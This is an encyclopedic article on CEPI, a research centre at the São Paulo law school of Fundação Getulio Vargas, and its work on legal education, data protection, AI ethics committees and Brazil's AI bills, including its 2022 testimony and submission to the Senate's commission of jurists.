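# CEPI at FGV Direito SP and the Brazilian AI regulation debate

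## The centre's origins and its work on legal education and the legal professions

The Centro de Ensino e Pesquisa em Inovação (CEPI, the Center for Teaching and Research on Innovation) is a research centre at FGV Direito SP, the São Paulo law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV). FGV is a private foundation that runs schools of law, economics, business and government in several Brazilian cities. CEPI studies how digital technology changes legal education, the work of lawyers and the law. Its subjects include data protection and artificial intelligence. In 2022 it gave evidence to a Senate commission whose draft became Brazil's main AI bill, PL (*projeto de lei*, or bill) 2338/2023.

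A law school centre can matter to AI policy in Brazil because Congress sometimes asks legal academics to draft technical legislation. The Senate did so in 2022, when it appointed a commission of jurists to write a replacement for the AI bills then pending. CEPI's aims include making public debate, court decisions and legal rules on new technologies better informed, according to its study *Panorama do Legal Operations no Brasil* (Feferbaum, Silva and colleagues, 2025).

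A bill needs the approval of both houses of Congress, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. The house where the bill starts votes first, and the other house then reviews it. If the reviewing house accepts the text unchanged, the bill goes to the president, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. Congress can override a veto. If the reviewing house changes the text, the first house accepts or rejects the changes before the bill goes to the president. PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, which passed it in December 2024, so any changes by the Chamber would go back to the Senate.

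The AI debate also draws on existing data protection law. The Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, sets the conditions under which companies and public bodies may use personal data, and gives people rights such as accessing and correcting data about them. The national data protection regulator, the ANPD, issues detailed rules under that law, investigates breaches and imposes penalties. The Senate's text of PL 2338/2023 would also have the ANPD coordinate AI oversight.

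### Founding, people and funding

In *Commitment to teaching, research, and innovation*, FGV Direito SP says it was created in 2002 as an alternative to Brazil's traditional model of teaching law, with participatory teaching and mostly empirical research. CEPI is one of more than a dozen research bodies at the school. Others work on taxation, criminal law, the Supreme Court, and human rights and business.

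CEPI grew out of a merger of two units. FGV Direito SP's *Research Bodies* names one, the Teaching and Research on Innovation Group (GEPI), and describes CEPI as "a 10-year experience in teaching and research". The other unit and the year of the merger are uncertain. The school lists CEPI projects that began as late as 2021, which suggests that the ten years start no earlier than about 2011. They may include GEPI's years before the merger. CEPI's project on teaching methods dates from 2005, so some of its work is older than the centre.

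FGV names Marina Feferbaum and Alexandre Pacheco da Silva as CEPI's coordinators. Feferbaum has also coordinated the law school's teaching-methodology area, which helps to explain why a centre for innovation has spent so much time on legal education. Ana Paula Camelo and Clio Nudel Radomysler, who led the academic side of the 2025 study, have repeatedly written about the legal professions for the centre.

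FGV and outside sponsors have funded CEPI project by project. FGV's presidency sponsored the centre's early survey of Brazilian legal education. Google Brasil and FGV supported a later study of technology and legal careers, according to *Technology in Court Proceedings* by the law firm Dannemann. Feferbaum and colleagues thank funders and institutional supporters of their 2025 study. A Brazilian AI law would regulate Google, so its support is relevant background to CEPI's later policy work. However, support for a study of legal careers is weak evidence that Google influenced what the centre told lawmakers about AI.

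Several other parts of FGV work on AI, and outsiders easily confuse them with CEPI. The Centro de Inovação, Administração e Pesquisa do Judiciário (CIAPJ), which studies the courts, belongs to a different division, FGV Conhecimento. That division, not CEPI, held the *II Fórum de Direito e Tecnologia* (2022), whose programme opened with a panel on the AI bill's progress through Congress and listed Ana Frazão, a member of the Senate's commission of jurists. The Centro de Tecnologia e Sociedade (CTS), which works on internet governance, data protection and AI, is part of FGV's separate law school in Rio de Janeiro. A Pedagogical Innovation Hub draws staff from across the foundation, including Feferbaum and Radomysler, and FGV lists a publication on ChatGPT in teaching as the hub's work.

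FGV also treats what its staff say in articles and interviews as personal opinion, not necessarily the institution's position. A newspaper column by a CEPI researcher therefore carries less institutional weight than a report or submission that the centre issues in its own name.

### Teaching methods and the Observatory of Legal Education

The centre's oldest work is on how law schools teach. FGV Direito SP's objectives for CEPI's research line on legal education are to diagnose the state of Brazilian legal education and its regulation, develop participatory teaching methods, and design curricula around them. In participatory teaching, students work through cases, simulations and projects, and lectures take up less of the course. Much of the output is practical. The school keeps an online database of class plans and teaching materials, and with the Inter-American Development Bank it built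 the Casoteca, a digital collection of teaching cases by its own professors and by researchers it chose through public calls.

The Observatory of Legal Education, which the school created in October 2013, was responsible for the diagnosis, according to FGV Direito SP's *Participatory legal teaching*. FGV Direito SP's *Law Teaching Observatory* sets out a plan to describe the regulation of law courses, the institutions that offer them, their professors and students, and their curricula and teaching methods. The researchers combined public data from INEP, the education ministry's statistics institute, and IBGE, the national statistics office, with case studies of particular courses. A scientific council of 12 academics from public and private institutions in different regions proposed topics and commented on the analysis.

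The Observatory's reports covered who offers law courses in Brazil, how federal student finance supports those courses, and who the students are. The reports used official data, which cover the whole country, as a single school's survey could not. These data describe enrolments and ownership far better than they describe classroom teaching, so any judgement about teaching had to rest on the case studies. The school has since closed the project.

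FGV Direito SP's own degree was another test of whether a new method could last. In *O desafio de institucionalizar inovações no ensino superior*, Ghirardi (2020) used qualitative, mainly bibliographic research to examine how the school set up and consolidated its course. José Garcez Ghirardi taught at the school and belonged to the Observatory's team, so this is an insider's account. The approach has survived. In its undergraduate curriculum plan, FGV Direito SP (2025) still links its method to fewer courses, which leaves room for projects and work outside class.

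FGV Direito SP first taught technology through short laboratory courses. In *Labtech*, a 90-hour undergraduate course begun in 2017, students build tools that automate legal documents and analyse the risks of emerging technologies. Its partners, Looplex and Finch Soluções, are legaltechs, companies that sell technology for legal work. Later editions dealt with chatbots and access to justice, and then with algorithmic governance and human rights. A start-up laboratory had opened in 2016, and that year CEPI also began a project on the legal aspects of innovation that covers start-up contracts, tax and intellectual property. The centre therefore had working ties to technology companies, and an interest in how regulation affects them, well before the Senate took up AI.

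### What law firms want from lawyers

According to FGV Direito SP, CEPI's research on the legal professions starts from the premise that technology will deeply change legal careers, and aims to identify the skills lawyers need, find the gaps in their training and propose curriculum reforms. The first project, in 2018, had support from Google Brasil. It studied how computing technologies associated with AI were reorganising legal tasks and what this meant for legal training. A second project examined the "legal innovation leader", a new kind of professional who manages technological change in a firm or legal department.

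The third project produced the most detailed numbers. In preparation, Camelo, Radomysler and colleagues mapped the literature on "soft" and "hard" skills in law (*Relatório temático #2*, 2022), and a companion report identified 27 emerging areas and functions in legal practice. The project's results appeared in *Formando a advocacia do presente e do futuro* (CEPI FGV Direito SP, 2023), which examined what skills law firms need, what new areas of practice have opened and where legal training falls short.

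A contractor telephoned 400 firms between September and November 2022. CEPI based its regional quotas on the number of lawyers registered with the Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil (OAB), the Brazilian bar association, and reported a margin of error of five percentage points for the whole sample. The researchers also contacted 48 organisations for interviews, including bar bodies, legaltech developers, professional associations and the education ministry, and 17 agreed.

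About 87% of firms already used tools to manage court cases, and 81% used tools for legal research. Analytical AI tools were less common, used by 48% of firms with more than 100 lawyers and 18% of firms with 41 to 100 lawyers. CEPI suggests that cost may explain the difference between the two groups.

The survey also partly tested the centre's premise. About half of the firms (52%) had created new areas or functions in the previous five years, most often in data protection (39%) and marketing (35%). Of these firms, roughly 60% rated technology's influence on the decision as high, fewer than CEPI had expected. The most common reason firms gave was client demand (33%), and the LGPD probably accounts for part of the growth in data protection teams.

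The answers about skills bear most directly on teaching. Firms ranked four groups of competences by importance, and then said whether they agreed that recent graduates had them:

| Competence | Share in the ranking of importance | Firms agreeing that recent graduates have it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge | 39% | 55% |
| Management | 26% | 21% or 30% |
| Social and emotional skills | 20% | 31% |
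| Technology | 15% | 82% |

CEPI's report gives both figures for management in different places, and management ranks near the bottom with either one. When firms named missing skills in their own words, legal knowledge again came first, at 25%, ahead of technology at 13%.

Firms ranked technology last in importance and thought graduates were already good at it. CEPI wondered whether that ease with technology came from the graduates' generation and owed little to their law degree. These findings are weak grounds for leaving technology out of a law degree, because the fieldwork ended in the month when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Using a system that drafts a whole petition requires much more legal judgement than the office tools most firms used then. The system can invent a precedent, and only someone who knows the law, or knows how to check it, will notice. The weakness in legal knowledge that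 firms reported therefore matters more once graduates work with such systems.

This is a reason to teach technology within core legal courses rather than in a separate course on software. In a contracts class, for example, students could draft a clause with an AI tool, trace every authority it cites, correct the errors, and explain the result to classmates playing the client. They would practise legal checking and client communication, two skills that firms found lacking. The exercise would also need a different kind of assessment, because marking only the finished clause would reward students who pasted in the tool's output.

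The survey gives this argument only limited support. It recorded employers' impressions of graduates but did not test anyone's ability. It also excluded one-person practices, although CEPI cites an estimate by the polling institute Datafolha that about two thirds of Brazilian lawyers work on their own. A student who will open a solo office in a small town may need a different mix of skills, probably with more emphasis on management. Only 14 interviews came from the North, too few for CEPI to treat that region's results as statistically valid.

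Employers barely measure the social skills that law schools are being asked to improve. Nearly all firms relied on CVs and individual interviews when hiring, 57% set a written legal test and only 20% used group exercises. CEPI points out that firms complain of weak social skills but seldom use group exercises, the only method on its list that would reveal them.

### Legal operations

The next study was about legal operations, or "legal ops", one of the new functions in the 2023 study. Legal ops covers the management side of legal work: budgets, suppliers, workflows, data and the choice of technology. Feferbaum and colleagues asked how the field had emerged in Brazil, which technologies it uses and when it becomes part of an organisation's strategy. They circulated a questionnaire in September and October 2024 and received 91 valid responses. They also interviewed professional associations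 and other specialists and prepared case studies of law firms, corporate legal departments and companies that sell legal ops as a service. They report 13 cases, but their breakdown by group adds up to 11.

Of the 91 organisations, 44 had a legal ops area, 38 had the functions without a separate area and nine had neither. These figures are a poor guide to how common legal ops is in Brazil, because organisations already interested in the subject had the most reason to answer. The study is more useful on what the work involves. Practitioners disagreed on whether legal ops is a department, a set of tasks or a way of thinking. The authors connect the growth of legal ops to Brazil's very high volume of litigation, which gives companies thousands of similar cases to manage at once.

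Participants worried that automation would replace human work, but most expected software to free lawyers for complex tasks. The study also found that pressure to cut costs was leading organisations to hire more junior staff while still asking for experience. This finding fits poorly with the participants' optimism, and a curriculum that prepares students for these jobs would have to address both.

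### Generative AI in legal education

CEPI studied generative AI in teaching through a project called "Artificial Intelligence and Higher Education", run with FGV's innovation hub and coordinated by Feferbaum. The centre presented the first phase at a meeting on 18 June 2024, described in FGV's *Experts debate generative AI’s growing impact on higher education* (2024). The researchers had reviewed academic articles from 2020 to 2024 and identified problems of plagiarism, inaccurate sources, bias, privacy, transparency and unequal access, along with possible responses such as new forms of assessment and lessons in AI literacy. Later phases were to examine how FGV and other institutions were handling these problems and what rules they had adopted.

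*Inteligência Artificial Generativa Na Educação Judicial*, an article from the same centre, addresses the same question in the training of judges. It also reviews literature, found through Web of Science and Google Scholar, to collect good practices for institutions that teach law. A law school can learn from such reviews which problems other educators have met, but not whether an AI literacy course or a redesigned exam improves what students learn. Much of the literature from 2020 to 2024 also predates the systems that students now use.

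Legal practice has moved quickly in the meantime. The *Relatorio Impacto da IA Generativa no Direito Edicao 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,800 legal professionals. State sections of the OAB produced it with the companies Trybe and Jusbrasil and the research institute ITS Rio. Among respondents who had adopted AI, 84% said it had met or exceeded their expectations. Yet 51% of respondents' organisations had no formal guidelines or plans for it, and only 34% had a budget for tools or training. Correio Braziliense (2026), which covered the launch, reported that 87% of respondents said AI saved them time, typically five to ten hours a week. Respondents volunteered, so enthusiasts may be over-represented, and Jusbrasil sells Jus IA, one of the tools in the survey.

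The OAB survey is not CEPI's, though at least one website has confused it with the centre's work. *A Revolução da IA Generativa no Setor Jurídico Brasileiro*, on the recruitment site AcademicJobs, credits CEPI with a May 2026 study that also has more than 1,800 respondents, and it reports some of the OAB survey's percentages as answers to different questions. Its figures are not safe to cite as CEPI's findings. The centre's own large survey of law firms still dates from 2022, when most of the firms had not yet adopted any AI.

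## Research on data protection, automated decisions and AI in public bodies

Brazilian law already covered some automated decisions before Congress began considering AI regulation. Article 20 of the LGPD lets people ask for a review of decisions that a company or public body makes about them solely by automated processing of their personal data. CEPI's work in this area includes data protection guides for universities, a framework for AI ethics committees and proposals to lawmakers.

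### Article 20 and the review of automated decisions

The right applies to decisions that affect a person's interests. *Guia de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, a guide for CEPI (Gomes and Gagliardi, 2020), explains that these include decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. People can also ask for clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision.

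The original 2018 text required a "natural person", meaning a human being, to carry out the review. In December 2018 a provisional measure, a presidential act that takes effect at once but needs later approval by Congress, removed those words. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019 by adding a paragraph that left the details to the ANPD, which could take a company's size into account. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph. He said the requirement would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand. *Direito à informação e à revisão de decisões informatizadas* (Sardinha, 2022) analyses the rights to information and review in light of that veto.

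People still have a right to a review, but the law does not specify who or what must conduct it. A company may give the case to an employee, but Article 20 does not stop it from using a second program or running the first one again. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation instead gives people a right not to face solely automated decisions that seriously affect them, with some exceptions, and usually a right to human intervention where an exception applies. Juliano Maranhão and a co-author trace the Brazilian approach to the legislature's wording of the right to review and the criteria for designing systems that protect people.

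The word "solely" also limits the right. If an employee approves each result with one click, the company can argue that a person made the decision, so Article 20 does not apply. The law does not specify how closely the employee must review each result.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan in her bank's app and a scoring program refuses her within seconds. She can first ask for a copy of the data the bank holds about her and have any errors corrected. She can then ask which criteria and procedures led to the refusal, and request a review. Correcting the data first matters because a program that runs again on the same wrong income figure will probably refuse her again. If the bank ignores her, she can complain to the ANPD.

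The bank does not have to reveal its trade secrets. It could plausibly withhold the program's source code and the exact weight of each factor, since a competitor could copy them and applicants could use them to manipulate their scores. It would be harder to justify withholding which kinds of data it used, or whether a recorded debt counted against her, because the right to information would then have almost no content. The LGPD does not specify exactly what a company may withhold. Fujimoto (2023), in *Segredo de negócios, proteção de dados pessoais e inteligência artificial*, examines this conflict between business secrecy and the rights to explanation and review.

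If the bank withholds information because of trade secrecy, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. This protects groups better than it protects the individual applicant. An audit could find that the system refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances, but it might miss one person's outdated debt record.

The regulator, the ANPD, could settle some of these questions. Its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026 has a project on AI that includes Article 20, and a technical note (ANPD, 2025) summarises responses to its call for contributions on AI. A useful rule would specify what a reviewer has to check and whether the reviewer must be able to change the result. Even a human reviewer would be of little help to the loan applicant without that power. PL 2338/2023 would add further rights.

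In their *Contribuição Conjunta à Comissão de Juristas sobre a Proposta de Regulamentação* (2022), CEPI and IP.rec, a technology law institute in Recife, called for human review throughout an AI system's life and rejected trade secrecy as an excuse for a lack of transparency.

### Data protection guides for universities

CEPI's data protection guides came out of FGV's own need to comply with the LGPD. In May 2019 the foundation began a compliance project, run by its internal controls office and a CEPI team under Alexandre Pacheco da Silva. The team worked out what the law required of a university, which holds enrolment records, exam results, staff files and research data. It also surveyed how FGV handled personal data and compared its practices with those requirements. FGV also wanted a procedure that other universities could copy and that might influence public authorities.

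The result was a series of six guides. *Guia de proteção de dados pessoais* (Almeida, 2020) deals with research data. Other volumes include *Marketing*, *Jornada Acadêmica* (academic journey) and *Crianças e Adolescentes* (children and adolescents). Most of the series is dated October 2020, a month after the main parts of the LGPD took effect, so universities had advice while they were still setting up their procedures.

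In their volume on human resources, Gomes and Gagliardi advise universities to collect only the data that a selection process strictly needs, such as an applicant's identity, contact details, education and experience. A university should generally not ask for certificates of lawsuits, criminal records or credit scores. It may make an exception where labour law allows one and the information is necessary to judge whether the applicant is reliable enough for the job, for example if they will handle money or work in security. Even then, it should consult its lawyers and then its data protection officer.

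The guide treats consent as the usual legal basis for handling applicants' data. Applicants must know what data the university will collect, why, and what happens if they refuse, such as having to leave the selection process. A general authorisation for any use is void. For sensitive data, such as information about a disability, the guide recommends limiting access, using secure servers and preferably encrypting the files. The university should delete data once it has no reason to keep them, but it may keep them until the time limit for a labour lawsuit has passed.

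The reliance on consent is the weakest part of this advice. An applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse, so European data protection authorities doubt that consent is freely given in most employment settings. The LGPD offers other legal bases that may fit a job application better, such as carrying out steps that a person requests before signing a contract.

The advice on credit scores is more relevant to automated decisions. If a university uses software to rank applicants for a librarian job, the guide's general rule is that credit scores should never enter the ranking. Article 20 would help a rejected applicant only afterwards, and only if she suspected something had gone wrong and asked. Limits on the data a system can use also protect people who never complain.

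The guides give institutions legal advice and do not measure what happens when people use their rights. Researchers could study Article 20 in practice by sending requests for information and review to a sample of banks, then recording how many replied, what they explained and how often they changed a decision. The results would show whether the loss of mandatory human review has made much difference.

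### Ethics committees inside organisations

Article 20 applies case by case, after a decision has been made. CEPI's later project on AI governance examined what an organisation can do while it is choosing or building a system. One proposal was an ethics committee to evaluate AI projects.

The centre had already discussed such committees at a roundtable on 15 and 16 December 2022 about a global code of ethics for technologists. Participants came from companies, the public sector, universities and civil society. CEPI FGV Direito SP's *Final report* (2023) records their view that supporters of a global code would have to justify the need for one to people in the Global North and the Global South. They thought a code should highlight bodies with diverse members, such as ombudsman offices and ethics committees, and that leaders would have to enforce it. They also knew of no extensive comparative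 research on the value of ethics and compliance policies in companies' technology projects.

CEPI planned to present its framework for ethics committees at an event on 16 and 17 March 2023. The programme, in FGV's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence in companies are central themes*, named Marina Feferbaum, Guilherme Forma Klafke and Alexandre Zavaglia Coelho as presenters. The other speakers included academics and representatives of Google, Meta, IBM, the stock exchange operator B3 and the health company Dasa. A director of FICO, a credit-scoring company, was to moderate a panel. The programme listed no one from a consumer group or a trade union. These companies know how AI projects work in practice, but they have an interest in showing that they can govern themselves.

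The framework has four parts, according to CCA Law Firm's *Eduardo Magrani participates in paper on governance of AI in organisations*. It defines the main concepts, sets out five pillars for adopting a committee and the possible ways to organise one, and explains how an organisation can choose among these structures based on how developed its governance already is. It ends with three case studies based on interviews and public documents. These can show how companies set up committees, but three are too few to establish whether committees prevent harm.

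Eduardo Magrani, a guest researcher on the project, later summarised the options. A committee can be internal, under the management or a particular department, or external. An external committee may have ties to the organisation, to a group of organisations with similar interests or to public authorities, or be fully independent. *Algorithmic Governance and AI Ethics Committee* (Magrani, 2023) also describes several roles that a committee can combine. The last column below adds an example that is not part of the framework, applying each role to a bank that is planning a new credit-scoring program.

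| Role | What the committee does | What it might do at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | Informs people about good practice and principles | Teach developers that a postcode can act as a substitute for race |
| Guiding | Proposes principles and conduct | Recommend leaving postcodes out |
| Preventive | Works to avoid and reduce ethical risks, and supervises | Compare refusal rates between groups before and after launch |
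| Rule-making | Writes rules that bind everyone in the company | Ban postcodes from all credit scoring |
| Decision-making | Can stop a project and assess staff conduct | Block the launch until developers remove postcodes |

Magrani recommends that the members include a computer scientist, a lawyer, an ethics specialist and someone who understands different social contexts. He would add a person with no expertise in the company's field, who can speak from the position of those the technology will affect. He gives this as his own advice, not the framework's. He also cites Adobe, whose review board can stop a technology that fails its principles, and Panasonic, whose committee mainly assesses risks.

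The main objection to such committees is that a company's own committee may not be independent. Managers may choose its members, control their careers and decide which projects the committee reviews. A member who opposes a profitable product then takes a personal risk, and the company can still advertise having an ethics committee. According to Magrani, internal committees know the company better, while external ones appear more impartial.

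CEPI's 2022 submission with IP.rec asked for mandatory ethics committees in some organisations, with socially diverse members who could include outsiders. Outside members would make the committees more independent, but the proposal made them optional, and they would have little independence if management could dismiss them at any time.

An independent committee is also of little use without power. IndiaAI's *Responsible AI Governance Framework*, from an Indian government portal, warns that an advisory committee can become a "talking shop" because executives keep the responsibility to act. It associates the lowest risk with committees that have enforcement powers, but warns that they can become a barrier to adopting AI. A sensible compromise would be to let a committee stop projects that can seriously harm people, such as systems that decide on credit, jobs or medical care, and only advise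 on others, such as a program that suggests meeting times. Members would also need fixed terms and access to every project they can stop.

Brazil's labour prosecution service (MPT) has since published its own practical guidance, the *Manual para Criação de Comitês de Ética em Inteligência Artificial (IA)*. The manual focuses on workers' health and safety, which gives AI ethics committees a more specific task than a general duty to consider ethics.

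### Courts and public administration

The stakes of automated decisions are higher in public bodies, because a person refused by a benefits agency cannot turn to a competing one. CEPI's clearest statement on the subject is again its submission with IP.rec, in which the two organisations asked lawmakers for specific rules on AI in public policy. The submission does not study how agencies use AI. The centre's review of generative AI in judicial education covers the training of judges, not the systems that courts run.

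FGV's best-known research on AI in the courts comes from CIAPJ, the foundation's centre for the study of the judiciary. Its first survey, in 2020, examined Brazilian courts' AI tools, their functions, the progress of each project and its effect on speed and productivity, according to CIAPJ FGV's *Nota Técnica sobre o Substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 21* (2022). A second edition in 2022 covered more variables. Bragança and Braga (2022) report in *Os desafios da regulamentação jurídica da inteligência artificial no Brasil* that more than half of the courts had an AI project in development or in use. Court staff had built most of the systems, for tasks such as sorting cases and improving how courts carry out orders.

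Article 20 probably offers little protection against mistakes by such tools, because it covers only decisions made solely by automated means. A program may place an appeal in the wrong group of similar cases, but a judge still signs the decision. The judiciary's own rules therefore matter more here.

The National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, issued its first AI rules in Resolution 332/2020. They covered ethics, transparency, governance, fundamental rights and non-discrimination (Senado Federal, 2024). In March 2025 the council replaced them with Resolution 615/2025, which also covers generative AI. The new resolution sorts systems by risk, requires human supervision and creates a national committee on AI in the judiciary. Judges may use generative AI as an aid, but they remain responsible for their decisions.

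Courts could also adopt the kind of AI ethics committee that CEPI studied in companies. Amorim's dissertation at the University of Brasília assesses such committees as a way to handle the ethical problems of the judiciary's AI projects. Because courts build many of their own tools, a committee would often have to judge the work of colleagues, so it would need members from outside the court, as a company's committee needs members from outside the company.

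## The first AI bill and the Senate's commission of jurists, 2020 to 2022

The National Council of Justice can make rules on AI only for the courts. Rules for companies and other public bodies need a law. The first general AI bill to pass either house of Congress was PL 21/2020, which Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced in February 2020. Luisa Canziani, the rapporteur (the member who reports on a bill and may redraft it), rewrote the text, and the Chamber approved it on 29 September 2021, as Palhares reported in *Câmara dos Deputados aprova Projeto de Lei que cria Marco Legal* (2021).

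### What PL 21/2020 would have done

The Chamber of Deputies' final text, *Estabelece fundamentos, princípios e diretrizes para o desenvolvimento e a aplicação*, has ten articles. Three list aims, values and principles, and two more give guidelines to public authorities. The principles include benefit to humanity, non-discrimination, transparency and safety, but their wording is often weak. For example, the bill only recommends that developers and operators try to find and reduce bias. People would have had a right to know that they were talking to an AI system, such as a chatbot, and who operated it. They could have learned the general criteria behind a system only where it posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights, and only within the limits of trade secrecy.

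The bill contained no penalties. The public bodies responsible for each sector could create duties later, but specific rules had to be "absolutely necessary" to make people comply with existing law, and the bodies would first have to consult the public and analyse each rule's likely effects. In a technical note separate from CEPI's work, FGV (2022) noted the lack of penalties and classed the bill's approach as an ethical framework.

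Liability was one of the most disputed parts of the bill. Later rules on AI were to start from fault-based liability, unless another law provided otherwise. This meant that a person who suffered harm would have to prove that someone had acted wrongly, for instance through carelessness. For harm to consumers, the bill kept strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, but each company would answer only for its own part in the harm.

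If hiring software rejects a job applicant because of her race, for example, the consumer exception probably does not help her, because she is not the employer's customer. She would have to show what the employer or the developer did wrong, and most of the evidence would be inside a system she cannot examine.

### The case for light rules

Supporters wanted the law to guide AI without restricting it. The Digital Front, a cross-party group in Congress that Canziani began leading in October 2021, argued that this approach would avoid halting future innovation. On the Chamber floor, Canziani said the text drew on the best international experience of regulating AI, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*.

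Good arguments support this position. A detailed law from 2021 could have imposed requirements that suited only that year's techniques, and small companies find compliance harder to afford than large ones do. The LGPD and the consumer code already applied to many AI systems. Sector regulators also know more than Congress about products such as medical devices. The bill required the authorities to weigh an AI system's risks against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI, so a program would not face stricter rules merely because it used AI.

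However, vague principles also give companies little certainty. A duty to "seek neutrality" does not specify which tests a developer should run or what error rate is acceptable. Data Privacy Brasil, a research and training organisation, commented on an earlier version of the bill in 2021. It accepted that principles can guide developers while regulators gain experience, but objected that the bill relied too heavily on them and was too weak on enforcement.

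The speed of the bill's passage also drew criticism. Silva, Pita and Costa (2022), in *Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, counted 28 bills on AI by the end of 2021, of which only PL 21/2020 had reached the second house. Advisers to the Digital Front told them that the Chamber had hurried to keep a more restrictive Senate bill, PL 872/2021, from becoming the main text. The researchers also describe the Front's business ties. The head of Google in Brazil opened the ceremony at which Canziani took over, and technology executives and trade associations fund and lead an institute that advises the Front. These ties are a reason to want evidence from people with other interests, though they do not refute the case for light rules.

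### How the commission worked

The Senate now had three general AI bills before it: PL 21/2020, PL 872/2021 and PL 5051/2019. On 17 February 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created the commission of jurists to draft a single bill to replace them. The commission wanted to repeat the open consultation behind the LGPD and the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet law of 2014. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the 18-member commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur. The members included Juliano Maranhão and Ana Frazão but no one from CEPI's team.

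Senado Federal's programme, *Audiências Públicas*, lists 12 panels over four days in April and May 2022. The speakers came from universities, industry associations, consumer and digital rights groups, and companies such as Google and Meta. Several parts of FGV had speakers, but only Alexandre Pacheco da Silva appeared for CEPI. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Mendes later reported that the commission had heard more than 50 experts and received more than 100 written contributions. The commission also held an international seminar in June, and five subgroups then drafted chapters of the new bill.

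This consultation was much wider than a few meetings with companies, but it still favoured specialists. Nina da Hora, a computer scientist who spoke on the same panel as Silva, warned that Brazil was holding the debate among people already involved in it. She wanted explanations that ordinary users could understand, such as why a face-recognition login fails to recognise them.

### Silva's testimony on transparency and trade secrets

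Silva spoke by video on 12 May 2022, on panel 8, which dealt with what makes AI systems reliable. In the Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he distinguishes transparency about the data that go into a system from transparency about how the model draws conclusions from those data. He thought companies had put up little resistance to the first. The second is harder, because some models are difficult to explain and companies protect them as trade secrets.

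He accepted that companies deserve this protection after investing heavily in a system. But secrecy also prevents people from understanding a decision that seems unfair and may have harmed them. He argued that a bill made up mostly of principles could not resolve this conflict, because principles are too general to make developers invest in finding bias. New companies in particular have reasons to put off that work and improve their products first.

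Silva proposed three measures:

- A regulator, preferably public, would set levels of risk, including a level too high to allow.
- Developers would have to keep internal reports on their models, training, tests and data, and on what they had done to reduce bias.
- The law would encourage companies to create internal governance bodies such as ethics committees.

The reports would help courts and regulators examine a disputed decision later. They would also let a company show that it had taken care, which Silva thought should count in its favour when liability was decided.

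He then compared two ways for a company to give this information to a regulator. It could hand over everything under a promise of confidentiality, or describe the system in general terms and give full details only of its measures against harmful results. Silva preferred the second option because a promise of confidentiality would not prevent the damage from a leak. The second option protects trade secrets well but weakens the check on the company, since a regulator might read that a bank had tested its credit program for racial bias and still be unable to repeat the test.

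Maranhão, who moderated the panel, asked whether an AI law should go beyond the LGPD. Article 20 of the LGPD provides a right to an explanation but also protects trade secrets, and it does not resolve the conflict between the two. Silva answered that Article 20 does not cover whether a company tested its system or tried to reduce bias. If companies do not have to record this, an audit by the ANPD may have nothing to examine. Maranhão also asked whether to classify risks generally or by sector. Silva wanted common rules on what companies must record and would let each sector add its own.

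Silva presented several of these points as his own view, so the document CEPI issued a month later is better evidence of the centre's position.

### The joint submission with IP.rec

IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP sent their submission on 10 June 2022, the last day of the extended deadline. They argued that an AI law should settle doubts and fill gaps that other laws leave, and that Congress should not pass one merely to have it. In their view, PL 21/2020 could not meet that purpose with principles alone.

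The two organisations considered the bill's definition of AI inadequate for the technology's many uses, but offered no wording of their own. The bill covered systems that can "learn to perceive and to interpret" their surroundings, and excluded automation that only follows preset rules. *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a submission by Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues for the internet research institute IRIS, supported the exclusion. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of 51 organisations, called the "learn to perceive" criterion broad and imprecise in its *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas* (2022). At the hearings, Jamila Venturini of the digital rights group Derechos Digitales made a good argument for a wider definition, pointing out that governments also use automated systems that do not learn but are just as opaque.

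In their submission, CEPI and IP.rec argued that the bill took AI's benefits for granted. They thought speed and efficiency should not permanently justify using a system, so its benefits had to be proven or provable. A welfare agency, for example, might have to show that its software finds eligible families more accurately than its staff do. The submission does not specify who would check this or how strong the proof must be.

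The two organisations wanted separate rules for sectors such as health, education and work, because the risks differ. In health, they asked for special protection for patient data and legal certainty about reusing it to train AI. They also wanted specific rules for public policy, where biased data or a lack of review can deny people their constitutional rights. They said the ban on discrimination should still allow affirmative action for historically disadvantaged groups.

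CEPI and IP.rec said that the use of facial recognition by police and criminal courts should count as at least high risk, because of repeated wrongful arrests and convictions that mainly affect Black people and other marginalised groups. Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, citing the technology's low accuracy, racial bias and role in mass surveillance. CEPI and IP.rec mentioned such bans and seemed sympathetic to them, and the words "at least" leave room for one, but they did not ask for it.

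The submission treats explainability as a condition for good human review. A reviewer who cannot see which factors produced a result can hardly judge whether it was wrong, for example when a delivery platform removes a worker without a clear reason. The request went beyond Article 20, which is limited to solely automated decisions, by including systems that support a human decision. Reviewers would examine the data, the performance measures and the use of the software as well as the model.

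The submission separately proposes human intervention, meaning that an operator could step in and change a system's decision. High-risk uses such as health care would have to allow this. The submission also calls human review indispensable throughout a system's life, but then describes it as mandatory where the problem is cultural or social, which leaves unclear whether a company would have to review an ordinary technical error.

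CEPI and IP.rec rejected fault-based liability in all cases, arguing that it does not suit the characteristics of AI. They did not specify what should replace it, or who should pay when several firms build one system. For example, a hospital might use a diagnostic program from a start-up that adapted one company's model and trained it on another's scans. If the program misses a tumour, the patient needs to know which of these four organisations to sue.

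IRIS gave a more complete answer, proposing strict liability for companies and institutions according to their role in the supply chain, so that victims would be compensated quickly. Whoever paid could then recover money from the others, and fault would matter at that stage. Individual employees and programmers would pay only if they were at fault.

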